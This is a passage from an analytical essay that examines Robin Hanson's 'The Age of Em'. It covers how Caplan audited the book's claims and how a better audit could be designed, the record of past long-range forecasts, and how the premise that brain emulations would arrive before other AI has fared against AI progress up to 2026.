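where m is the number of items per group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Caplan's pages supplied an average of 3.8 usable passages each. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 1.56 times as large, the 19 passages are worth about 12 independent ones, and the interval widens to 36 to 84 percent. If ρ is 0.5, it widens to 31 to 87 percent.

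Five pages are too few to measure ρ. The share of rejections ranged from one in three on page 336 to four in five on page 304, no more variation than chance would produce. But all six docility objections came from pages 241 and 304. With two other pages in their place, Caplan might have raised that objection much less often, so the estimate of how much docility matters is less reliable than the overall count.

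The choice of passages within each page also matters. Hanson counted about 35 claims on the five pages and didn't know how Caplan had picked his 23 quotations. That leaves about a dozen claims that Caplan didn't judge individually. His rejection rate is 39 percent (12 of 31) if he would have accepted all of them, and 77 percent if he would have rejected them all. The draw also left out the book's physics, which docility hardly affects.

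Vague claims tend to raise a forecaster's score because a critic can accept them without agreeing on anything specific. The first claim Caplan accepted from the passage was that an em economy would grow "much faster" than ours. He called this reasonable, but explained that he took it to mean a few extra percentage points of growth a year, whereas Hanson meant that the economy would double every month. The count includes this as an agreement, although growth is the subject on which they disagree most.

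Even a clear verdict shows only what one critic thinks. Hanson and Caplan are both economists, so they may be relying on the same mistaken assumption when they agree that few humans could compete with ems for jobs. Caplan's rejections don't prove the predictions wrong either, because a judge who shared his low figure for em growth, for example, would mark down many predictions that might come true.

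### Designing a better audit

An auditor should list the claims before anyone judges them. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer project to grade the predictions in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is a useful model. It split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order, with a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers had to judge each statement exactly as written and ignore the others. Somebody other than the forecast's author or a critic should do the splitting, because a passage with two sound claims and one bad one can count as one failure or as two successes and a failure, depending on how it is split.

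The project also had a rule against giving vague statements the benefit of the doubt. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* explained that raters need such a rule because only charitable readers will think a vague prediction basically true. Another rule was that a prediction must let someone who believes it do better than someone who doesn't. The claim that two groups of ems will live differently from us in different ways fails this test, but a claim that most ems will live in ten cities or fewer would pass, because an investor could use it to decide where to buy land.

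Some claims lose part of their meaning when an auditor makes them precise. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) offers a way to score such claims as written. Readers estimate the probability that the text implies for a definite event, and the auditor scores those estimates. For the passage on cities, ten readers might each estimate the probability Hanson seems to give to most ems living in ten cities or fewer. If their answers ranged from 20 to 90 percent, the passage would be too vague to count for or against him.

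Hanson and Caplan should also agree on what each claim means before the raters see it. After the audit, Hanson tried to restate part of Caplan's critique in terms Caplan would accept. In his reply on Bet On It, Caplan marked some of these restatements correct and others only partly correct, and said Hanson understood him better than before. Having this exchange before the audit would have prevented the dispute over the misread passages.

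The claims should come from as many pages as possible, spread across the whole book. With 100 claims from 100 pages and a rejection rate of 63 percent, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 20 claims from each of five pages and a ρ of 0.2, it is about 21 points, hardly better than Caplan's. Qiu found a similar loss of precision in a mathematics test for language models. When 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100, the typical random error in the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points.

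Each claim needs several raters who know the relevant field. Hanson thought readers should pay most attention to reviewers who find fault in an area they know well. One of his early reviewers, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that anyone knows what ancient foragers valued, since few forager societies survived into historical times and anthropologists recorded those few with their own biases. An anthropologist could say whether the field has an answer to that. Auditors should also recruit more raters than they need, because only nine of the 18 people who first volunteered to assess Kurzweil's predictions assessed any.

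Raters should answer Hanson's two questions separately. For the first, they could say whether standard theory supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. For the second, they could give the probability that the claim would be true in an em world. If theory supports a claim but most raters doubt it, the theory may not apply to ems. A claim that theory doesn't address would need other evidence, however likely the raters thought it was.

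An auditor could also turn Hanson's ranking into a real measurement. The auditor could give ten social scientists the premises and a month to write forecasts, mix their claims with Hanson's, and have raters score them all without knowing who wrote each one. The auditor could then compare the writers on the accuracy and number of their claims.

The raters would then judge the claims again with one premise changed at a time. They might suppose that ems are docile, that governments restrict copying, or that ems own nothing. With eight premises, each claim has nine versions, including the original, so 100 claims with three raters each would require 2,700 judgements. At a minute each, that is 45 hours of work, or an hour and a half for each of 30 raters. The answers would show how many predictions depend on docility, including any that it makes more likely.

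Nobody can check the raters' answers against an em world, but an auditor can still reward careful answers. Under reciprocal scoring, raters earn more when their answers are close to those of another group answering the same questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports an experiment in which people scored this way were significantly more accurate than people who simply reported their beliefs, and about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes. The method suits the question about consensus theory, because consensus means agreement among specialists. It works less well for the question about truth, because raters who all made the same mistake would still get full marks.

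In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools of thought work together and stake their reputations on forecasts, using scorecards that encourage them to honour the bets. Hanson and Caplan couldn't settle a bet about ems, but they could settle one about experts' opinions. For example, an auditor could survey growth economists to test Caplan's prediction that nearly all of them would side with him against a monthly doubling of the economy.

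## Comparing the method with the record of long-range forecasts

Experts can judge whether a prediction follows from accepted theory, but they can't show that predictions made this way come true. Hanson had no em society to observe, so he used older forecasts. In a passage of the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, he gives five examples to show that people can foresee more than the immediate future: the falling costs of products such as solar cells, a collection of about a thousand technology forecasts, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967), John Elfreth Watkins's article *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (1900), and Xanadu, a hypertext project that Hanson worked on.

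Alexander replied that Hanson was overstating his case, because every forecaster except Watkins had looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most of the predictions were simple numbers, such as population size, rather than complex pictures of a society.

| Example | What the forecasters predicted | Years ahead | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost curves | A number, the cost of one unit | Up to a few decades | Researchers, using later cost data |
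| Technology forecasts | The dates of technical milestones | Up to 25 or so | Analysts, using later documents |
| *The Year 2000* | 100 inventions | 33 | A panel of eight experts |
| Watkins's article | Devices, numbers and social changes | 100 | Alexander, by his own judgement |
| Xanadu | A communication system and its uses | About 10 | Nobody outside the project, apparently |

### Numbers and dates

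Products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of a technology. Hanson relies on the one called Wright's law:

log y = a log x + b

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, x is the number of units made so far, and a and b are constants that depend on the product. If each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 percent, a is about −0.32, and a tenfold rise in x cuts the cost by a little over half. The researchers fitted each formula to the earlier years of 62 cost records and tested it on the later years. Wright's law did best, but a formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well.

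This is good evidence that people can predict costs, but Hanson takes the cost of an em as part of his premise. Someone might use a cost curve to estimate when computers will be cheap enough to run a brain, but not to predict whether ems will marry or how they will govern their cities.

Hanson cites a 2013 study by Charbonneau and colleagues that compared the predicted dates of technical milestones with the actual dates. He reports that the forecasts were significantly better than random, even 10 to 25 years ahead, and that on average the milestones came a few years early. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes what appears to be the same collection, which a consultancy assembled for the US Department of Defense. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 clear enough to assess,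 and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess.

The results may be too favourable if the analysts found successes easier to verify, since an invention that never arrives may leave no records.

A less encouraging paper from the same team, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that long-range forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would, and that milestones were as likely to come late as early. Such comparisons depend on the range of dates allowed for the random guesses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by the team's version of random guessing.

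Fye and colleagues examined nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Hanson mostly asks what would happen after an invention, which is a different question from either.

### Inventions

Alexander's remark about simple numbers doesn't fit the best-known part of *The Year 2000*, a list of 100 innovations that Wiener and Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a leading futurist, thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-grade scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average grade of "Okay" or better. The panel gave good grades to the predictions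 of satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers. It rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than 50 percent. Hanson's figure of 50 percent for other technology is slightly generous, because the other fields must average less than 45 percent if the whole list averages 45 percent.

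Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these forecasts. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that they meant this fairly literally. Kahn and Wiener also listed less likely inventions, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows chances as high as 83 percent, so the forecasts on the main list should be likelier still. Someone who gives each of 100 events a 90 percent chance, when only 45 happen, has an average Brier score of 0.45. Giving every event a 50 percent chance earns a better score, 0.25, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident enough to do worse than a person with no opinion.

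The rest of their book is more like Hanson's. They described "surprise-free" projections of the whole world, with variations on each. They said such a projection might have far less than a 1% chance of coming true and still be more likely than any of 999 alternatives. Hanson says much the same about his baseline scenario. But neither Albright nor Muehlhauser graded these projections, so the scores Hanson cites cover only the part of the book least like his own.

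### Whole societies

Watkins described a society a century ahead without deriving it from a theory. He told readers of the *Ladies' Home Journal* (1900) that he had asked leading scientists and scholars what would happen in their own fields and had carefully transcribed their answers, so his article is closer to an expert survey.

Some of the answers were impressive. They predicted that doctors would use "rays of invisible light" to see and photograph a living heart, and that people would send photographs over any distance by telegraph. Others were badly wrong. They predicted that rats and mice would be extinct, wild animals would live only in menageries, and the fastest ships would take two days from New York to Liverpool. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) said Watkins deserved to be remembered for his foresight, and Hanson says he did a good job on many basic features of society. Alexander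 judged only eight of 28 predictions (29 percent) even somewhat correct. He was fairly generous, since he gave credit for the prediction that Americans would grow two inches taller, although the same sentence wrongly put life expectancy at fifty.

Even counting Watkins's predictions is difficult. In *The next (last) 100 Years*, Rose (2007) counts 29 and notes that a single prediction may be partly right and partly wrong. For example, Watkins expected airships to be deadly in war but unable to compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers. If aeroplanes count as airships, he was right about war and wrong about travel. He also forecast 350 to 500 million people in "America and its possessions". The population in 2000 was under 300 million, but he expected Mexico and Nicaragua to join the United States, and adding their populations would bring the total into his range.

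Alexander was most interested in a prediction about spelling. In *Alphabet Futurist John Elfreth Watkins Jr*, Logan quotes Watkins as saying that everyday English would drop C, X and Q, "abandoned because unnecessary", once newspapers led a change to spelling by sound. The letters do mostly duplicate others; for example, K or S could usually replace C. But a newspaper that changed its spelling alone would only annoy its readers. Alexander thinks Hanson overlooks the same problem when he assumes that a more competitive world will move towards the best institutions.

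The comparison fits citywide auctions better than practices one firm can adopt alone. Competition also puts little pressure on spelling, since a newspaper loses almost nothing by printing the letter Q. Efficient standards are sometimes adopted, as the metric system has been in nearly every country, but this usually took a government that could make everyone switch.

Xanadu is the example whose reasoning most resembles Hanson's. Ted Nelson, who started the project, imagined a worldwide system of linked documents, and its developers worked out how people would use it. Hanson took part from 1984 to 1993 and says the participants correctly anticipated many key aspects of the Web. This is one participant's recollection of the successes, and there were also important misses. Xanadu's designers wanted two-way links and automatic payments to authors whose work others quoted, but the Web spread without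 either.

### What later reviews found

In a 2019 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He concluded that there is very little to learn from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters stated their confidence, and hardly any study compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending a trend. He also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts from the team behind the Defense Department collection, but found so many problems with it that he advised against drawing major conclusions.

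Forecasters often had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check their work. Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) summarizes a debate in which Hanson argued that most people don't care much about accuracy, since they use predictions to show their loyalties or authority. He proposed letting forecasters bet on their predictions.

Karnofsky (2022) was more optimistic in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and rated how difficult each prediction was and whether it came true. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. In 1964, for example, Asimov foresaw phones with screens that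 would show documents and photographs as well as the caller. Karnofsky thinks people who weigh evidence and counterarguments should do better than writers making casual guesses, which is plausible, though his study didn't test it.

Success rates are also hard to compare because graders use such different standards. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 127 of 147 predictions by Ray Kurzweil (86 percent) as correct or essentially correct. A strict reading of the list he cited gives 7 percent.

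The reviews agree that some subjects are easier to forecast than others. Albright's panel and Fye and colleagues both found forecasts about computers more accurate than most. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found that forecasts of information technology did better than forecasts of technology meant to have physical effects. This is mildly encouraging for the technical side of the em forecast. But most of Hanson's book is about social consequences, and *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives a researcher's impressions after reading many old predictions, suggests that futurists are much worse at foreseeing the long-term social consequences of technologies than at foreseeing which technologies are feasible.

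Forecasters with good incentives have mostly answered short-range questions. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, closed within six months. An older project of his included questions up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in that project had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. On public forecasting sites, Rethink Priorities found few scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead. Forecasters on these sites tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and this bias seemed to grow with the time horizon.

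### Five ways to study an em world

A researcher could study the same em society by several methods, each suited to different questions.

| Method | A question it suits | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | When will it cost less to run an em than to hire a person? | Costs depart from the trend |
| A set of scenarios | Which laws would work whether ems are free, enslaved or rare? | Events fall outside every scenario |
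| A forecasting tournament | Will anyone emulate a mouse brain by 2035? | Forecasters score badly when the date arrives |
| Fiction | What reactions to copying might planners overlook? | Readers find that the society contradicts its own premises |
| Theory applied to a premise | If copying is cheap, do wages rise or fall? | The premise holds and wages move the other way |

Extrapolating a trend gives an exact answer, but a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the forecast over time. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to run an em. If the cost halves every two years, it falls to about $1,000 in 20 years, but if it halves every three years, it is still almost $10,000. A correct trend can also lead to a wrong conclusion about society. In *Futurewise* (1998), Patrick Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he expected people to respond by having many of them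 at home.

Scenario sets are useful when people must prepare for something before they can agree on its probability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure such scenarios rather than as single estimates to plan around. But a large enough set is hard to prove wrong. If ten scenarios cover every outcome from free ems to a ban on copying, one of them will look right whatever happens. A fairer test is whether people who prepared with the scenarios coped better than people who didn't.

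Failed forecasts are easiest to see in tournaments, but accuracy may fall quickly as people forecast further ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were hardly better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best forecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Organizers could also ask what wages would be if ems existed, but they would have to cancel the question if ems never arrived, so forecasters would have little reason to work on it.

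Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Someone asking about ems would therefore have to distinguish the date when ems could do most jobs from the date when they do them.

Fiction is good at exploring how people would react to an invention. *Asimov on science fiction*, a reader's summary of Asimov's essays, describes his example of a writer in 1880 imagining cheap cars. The writer might foresee suburbs, and then realize commuters would need somewhere to park. Henry Farrell similarly valued novels about emulated minds for suggesting rival societies. But novelists don't claim their stories will come true, and Arb left fiction out when it graded the three writers. Readers can still check whether a fictional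 society could work.

Only theory both explains why cheap copying should lower wages and can be corrected before any ems exist, since economists can look for mistakes in the reasoning. It is weakest where several outcomes are stable, and a set of scenarios would work better in those cases. A researcher could also combine the methods, using trends to estimate when ems might arrive, theory to work out the effects on wages and growth, and novels to find outcomes that the theorist had missed.

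### The nearest historical matches

None of the scored forecasts closely matches Hanson's method. A close match would assume a technology that didn't yet exist, use accepted theory to derive many features of the resulting society, look decades ahead, and be graded by independent judges. The scored lists of inventions looked decades ahead and were graded independently, but they neither started from an assumed technology nor used theory to derive the society it would produce. Daniel McFadden's forecast for the BART railway applied theory to a new technology and was very accurate, but it looked only a few years ahead and covered only travel in one region.

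H. G. Wells came closer in *Anticipations* (1901), a nonfiction book about how mechanical progress would change society. He reasoned that faster transport would let people spread out from crowded cities into suburbs, which they did. In the same book, he could not imagine submarines doing much except suffocating their crews. *Anticipations* shows that it is possible to work out important social effects from a change in technology, but a success that is still famous a century later is weak evidence of how often such reasoning works.

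Economists could start a better record by applying the method to technologies that may arrive soon. For each one, they would publish social predictions with probabilities and ask another group to predict the same outcomes by extending present trends. If they covered 20 technologies and eight arrived within ten years, judges could compare the two groups' predictions for those eight. The predictions for the other 12 would remain untested, as the em forecast is now.

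## Checking the premises against events since 2016

Nobody can check Hanson's predictions about em society until ems exist, but events over the past ten years already bear on his premises. They cast the most doubt on his assumption that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. If that assumption is wrong, employers can buy other AI software to do the work, and they have much less reason to copy a brain.

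### Why Hanson expected emulations first

To estimate the pace of other AI, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own field had moved towards human ability over the past twenty years. According to Slate Star Codex, they typically said 5 to 10 percent. At that pace, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson expected ems within roughly a century, in which time other AI would cover only another 25 to 50 percent of the distance.

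He also needed the em era to last long enough to be worth a book. On Overcoming Bias, he supposed that other kinds of AI would take three centuries to develop at past rates of progress, during which the economy would double about twenty times, once every fifteen years. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An em economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. A typical em would experience at least a century during each doubling, or at least a thousand years in all.

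Some readers thought ems would greatly shorten AI research, since a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, might finish it in a fraction of a second. Hanson replied that such a team would cost at least as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to become huge before anyone could afford it. He added that, where it has been measured, the rate of research progress seems to grow with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many researchers would then make progress only ten times faster.

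On Slate Star Codex, Alexander accused Hanson of holding AI and emulation to different standards. For AI, Hanson set aside surveys in which researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied on his own conversations instead. For emulation, he cited a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, didn't ask a single neuroscientist. Alexander also doubted that AI progress would stay at its old pace as funding grew and tools improved. Hanson had answered that extra research funding usually produces much less than a proportional gain. Alexander looked up the paper Hanson cited for this and found that it was about government spending on agricultural research and crop productivity.

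Alexander's other argument came from the history of technology. Engineers built cars without copying muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings, so he expected engineers to build thinking machines without copying brains. In 2016, AI programs could already beat chess grandmasters, while the people trying to emulate a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, were still struggling to make it wriggle.

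Hanson's question had one advantage over the surveys, because researchers know the recent history of their own field better than they know when a distant invention will arrive. But estimating that a field has covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI requires knowing how long that distance is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he grants that we don't have a good sense of how much research human-level AI still requires. He used this uncertainty to argue that human-level AI was unlikely to be only five years away, and he thought the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. But the same uncertainty also undermines his own estimate of 200 to 400 years.

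### Cowen's doubts

Tyler Cowen, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called the book stimulating and wonderful but did not expect the future it describes to happen. In Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?*, he wrote that none of the neuroscientists he knew had ever mentioned that uploaded brains might come to dominate civilization, and that the profession didn't seem to be thinking about it. Supporters of the em scenario claim to know several fields, including physics and computer science. Cowen replied that claiming knowledge of more fields doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth unless they can convince the specialists.

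Hanson answered that Cowen "has spent too much time around media pundits" if he expected a buzz about big changes in the next few centuries. Commenters on Overcoming Bias quote more of his reply, in which he was happy to accept neuroscientists' expertise, mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. He thought academics stay quiet about the rest because they dislike giving opinions they can't support with academic evidence.

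That is a fair account of why scientists might not bring up ems at lunch. But the difficulty of scanning and modelling decides whether ems arrive before other AI, so Hanson had good reason to ask them about it.

Cowen also argued from market prices, which Hanson usually trusts more than experts. Cowen saw no sign of an age of em in the prices of hundred-year bonds. But distant risks barely affect a bond's price. Suppose such a bond pays 4 percent a year and the market interest rate is also 4 percent. Payments after year 80 make up about 4 percent of today's price, since 1/1.04^80 is 0.043. An investor who saw a 10 percent chance that ems would arrive in year 80 and wipe out all later payments would offer only 0.4 percent less for the bond. If the same risk came in year 20, the investor would offer 4.6 percent less, which traders might notice. The lack of a visible discount in 2016 was therefore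 some evidence against ems by 2036 but almost none against ems by 2096.

The best forecast in this exchange came from a commenter on Overcoming Bias, who expected neural networks to succeed before brain scanning did. He thought that training them would be cheaper than scanning an expert's brain, because people were already training them and finding them useful, whereas scanning required a new technology.

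### Other AI in late 2026

At the pace Hanson's experts described, AI would have covered another 2.5 to 5 percent of the distance to human ability between 2016 and 2026. It has almost certainly covered far more. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues published a report on forecasting AI for RAND, a policy research organization. Language models did most of the drafting, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. thezvi reports in *AI #170* that judges were using a program called Learned Hand that year to summarize legal motions and draft tentative rulings. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years of release, because the best models already score near the top.

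None of this shows how much distance remains. Drafting doesn't involve physical work or most of what a manager does in a year, and high test scores may not mean good performance in a job.

Hanson prefers to measure AI by income. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he noted that human brains earn more than half of the world's income, far more than people spend on computer hardware and software. AI is clearly less than halfway by that measure. But income lags behind what AI can do, because firms take years to reorganise and a program that does a $100 job for $2 adds only $2 to the machines' share. The premise is also about the day ems arrive, so AI's progress between now and then matters most.

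Forecasters now expect human-level AI fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put general human-level AI in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers, the kind of evidence that Hanson set aside, had a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey one year before. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect general AI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that all these methods have serious weaknesses, but the forecasts have all moved earlier. They also treat investment in AI as an informed bet, so Cowen's test of looking at where the money goes now favours AI that doesn't copy brains.

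### Brain emulation in late 2026

Emulation has progressed too, from a much lower starting point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Simulated worms now reproduce some basic behaviours, an advance on the failures Alexander described. Models of the whole fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how certain circuits contribute to feeding and grooming. Researchers have run only feasibility tests for mice and humans.

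Hanson told Horgan that ems would need three technologies, one of which is scanning. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to show the connections between cells is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the wiring of 104.

The cost of scanning gives a rough idea of how far off brain emulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm, some forty years ago, and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost fell by the same factor of 165 over the next forty years, a human brain would cost about $52 billion, and after another forty years about $320 million. This projection is optimistic because human neurons are larger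 and harder to trace than a fish's, though it may also be pessimistic because AI already does much of the tracing and could speed it up. Either way, Hanson's guess of roughly a century has held up much better than his estimate for other AI.

Modelling the cells may be harder than scanning them. A wiring diagram doesn't reveal how strongly each connection acts, so researchers also want recordings of the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply that knowledge to larger brains. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation has to include.

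Computers are a smaller obstacle. One modern chip can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain in real time, but holding that brain in memory would take four to seven chips. With the same amount of memory per neuron, a human brain would need 4,500 to 9,000 chips, so an em would be very expensive to employ on today's hardware.

Experts on artificial minds also expect other AI to come before brain simulations. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters early in 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Respondents considered brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of subjective experience, with a median probability of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning systems. But when they estimated how likely each kind was to be conscious first, the medians were 50 percent for machine learning and 15 percent for brain simulation.

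The question was about consciousness, not work, and the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. For both reasons, 15 percent looks high as an estimate for Hanson's premise. A brain simulation could be the first conscious machine even if unconscious AI had already taken most jobs, and 89 percent of respondents thought conscious machines were unlikely to arrive before general human-level AI.

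### What is left of the premise and the 10 percent

The premise that ems would arrive before other human-level AI is now very probably false. Other AI has advanced much faster than Hanson's experts suggested, and emulating a human brain still looks likely to take at least several decades. Ems could come first only if other AI stalled for a long time or governments stopped it while letting emulation continue. A general slowdown in technology wouldn't be enough, because it would slow emulation too.

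Hanson's 30 percent estimate can stand because it assumes the premises are true, but his unconditional estimate of 10 percent needs revising. If the premises now have a 5 percent chance of all being true, and the analysis is useless otherwise, the unconditional figure falls to 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent. Even a 15 percent chance would give only 4.5 percent. The figure stays near 10 percent only if the book is also a decent guide to worlds without ems. If it informs 10 percent of situations there, the total is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 11 percent.

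Hanson had already moved the other way. In the later post on Overcoming Bias, he raised his unconditional estimate to 80 percent and offered to bet at even odds. He quoted the book's original figure as 5 percent, though reviews of the 2016 edition quote 10. The new figure is for a different claim. It is the chance that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, employers will pay more than some share of world income for em work, and that the book will then be a useful guide. Hanson left the number of doublings and the share of income blank. Since the claim applies only once cheap ems exist, the new figure can't be compared with the old 10 percent.

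Hanson argued that ems could thrive even if they came late. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel because it has a simple, uniform advantage, whereas cars never replaced walking because people travel in so many different ways. Mental work is also very varied, like travel. AI currently benefits from hardware that keeps improving, but ems would run on the same hardware, so Hanson expected them to win back many jobs that humans had lost. He thought his scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income.

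This is Hanson's best defence of the book, but it assumes that AI will remain a collection of separate tools that improve one at a time. He called it "crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights and quickly build a system that could do nearly everything. He was partly right, in that several companies now sell similar models and none has taken over. But a single method, training very large networks on a lot of data, has improved performance on many kinds of work at once. That makes AI more like asphalt than he supposed, and less likely to leave room for ems. A commenter also questioned whether employers would value human social skills as much as Hanson expected, pointing out that bank clerks, unlike cash machines, maintain relationships with customers.

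### What Hanson says now

Hanson was still presenting the scenario in a 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after the book came out, he concedes that emulation is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first AI to reach human level. A much weaker defence he gives is that if a hundred books about the future are worth having, one should cover a future with a 1 percent chance, and he thinks ems have at least that.

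The 1 percent is easy to accept, but the "substantial chance" is harder to defend, and he offers no new evidence for it when discussing ems. He says only that language models could still develop in so many ways that their future is harder to predict than that of ems. This is a good reason to study ems if you want a tractable problem, but it doesn't make them more likely to come first.

Hanson now expects the em era to arrive later than he had hoped, because he believes the merging of cultures has damaged humanity's capacity for cultural evolution. He expects our civilization to peak and decline, and others to replace it, before ems eventually appear. His reason for the later date is unrelated to language models.

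In a 2026 remark that thezvi quotes, he compares current language models to research assistants who sit beside a professor all day. He says they give him decent first drafts and feedback but "can't be trusted on their own".

### Which predictions survive without emulations

In his 2016 *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg observed that much of the economics doesn't depend on brain emulation. He called copyable workers "economic plutonium" because they let investors turn capital almost directly into labour, and he thought this would transform the economy whether the workers were ems or other AI. The table sorts the main predictions by what they require.

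| Prediction | What it needs | If other AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls close to running costs | Cheap copying and competing sellers | Holds if enough firms sell similar models |
| The economy grows much faster | Factories that can make workers | Holds |
| Employers train one worker and run many copies | Cheap copying | Holds, and AI companies already do it |
| Many copies end after a short task | Cheap copying and workers who don't refuse | Holds, but human fatigue no longer sets the length |
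| Fast workers stay near each other | The speed of light and human reaction times | The limit remains, but the distances change |
| Humans keep their property | Shared laws, and workers who own things | Much less certain |
| Most workers are subjectively fifty or older | Minds that gain skill and then stiffen with age | Fails |
| Copies of one person form trusting clans | Human loyalty and shared memories | Unknown |
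| Workers marry, worship, rise early and swear | Human minds | Fails |

The predictions that hold are nearly the same ones Hanson told Caplan would survive if ems were docile. In both cases the workers may have no goals of their own, so the remaining predictions are those based on calculations about copying and building.

Even the wage prediction means something different if AI models do the work instead of ems. An em earning a subsistence wage is a person and may be content, whereas an AI model's "wage" is the price customers pay the company that owns it. If there are only a few such companies, that price can stay well above the running cost, as em wages could if there were only a few clans. One reader who returned to Overcoming Bias after language models had become common thought the book's exact mechanism was unlikely, but still used its economics to imagine a world with many such models.

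Hanson now applies his argument about shared laws and property to AI in general. He told Info-Tech Research Group that humans would be in more danger if AIs had their own institutions on separate islands, where they might ask what humans were doing for them. But even under shared laws, an AI can't fear losing property unless it owns some. Today's models don't have the savings that would have given old ems that fear.

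The predictions about character are the hardest to apply to language models. These models learned from human writing and can discuss marriage or swear convincingly, but that is weak evidence that they can stand in for ems, even roughly. Hanson's reasoning starts from facts about people, such as a link between marriage and productivity, and that link need not hold in a system that has never had a spouse. The economic experiments by Dong, Kunievsky and Evans are another reason for caution, because models of behaviour fitted to language models predicted much less well when a problem was presented differently.

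On Slate Star Codex, Alexander had already complained that Hanson's future kept humanlike workers at the centre, as *Star Wars* kept human pilots in its starfighters. He expected AI that would be "totally inhuman" and much harder to write sympathetic stories about. Language models are more humanlike in conversation than that suggests. But they don't grow old, and employers don't have to let them fall in love, so the book's chapters on aging and love won't apply unless ems are developed.
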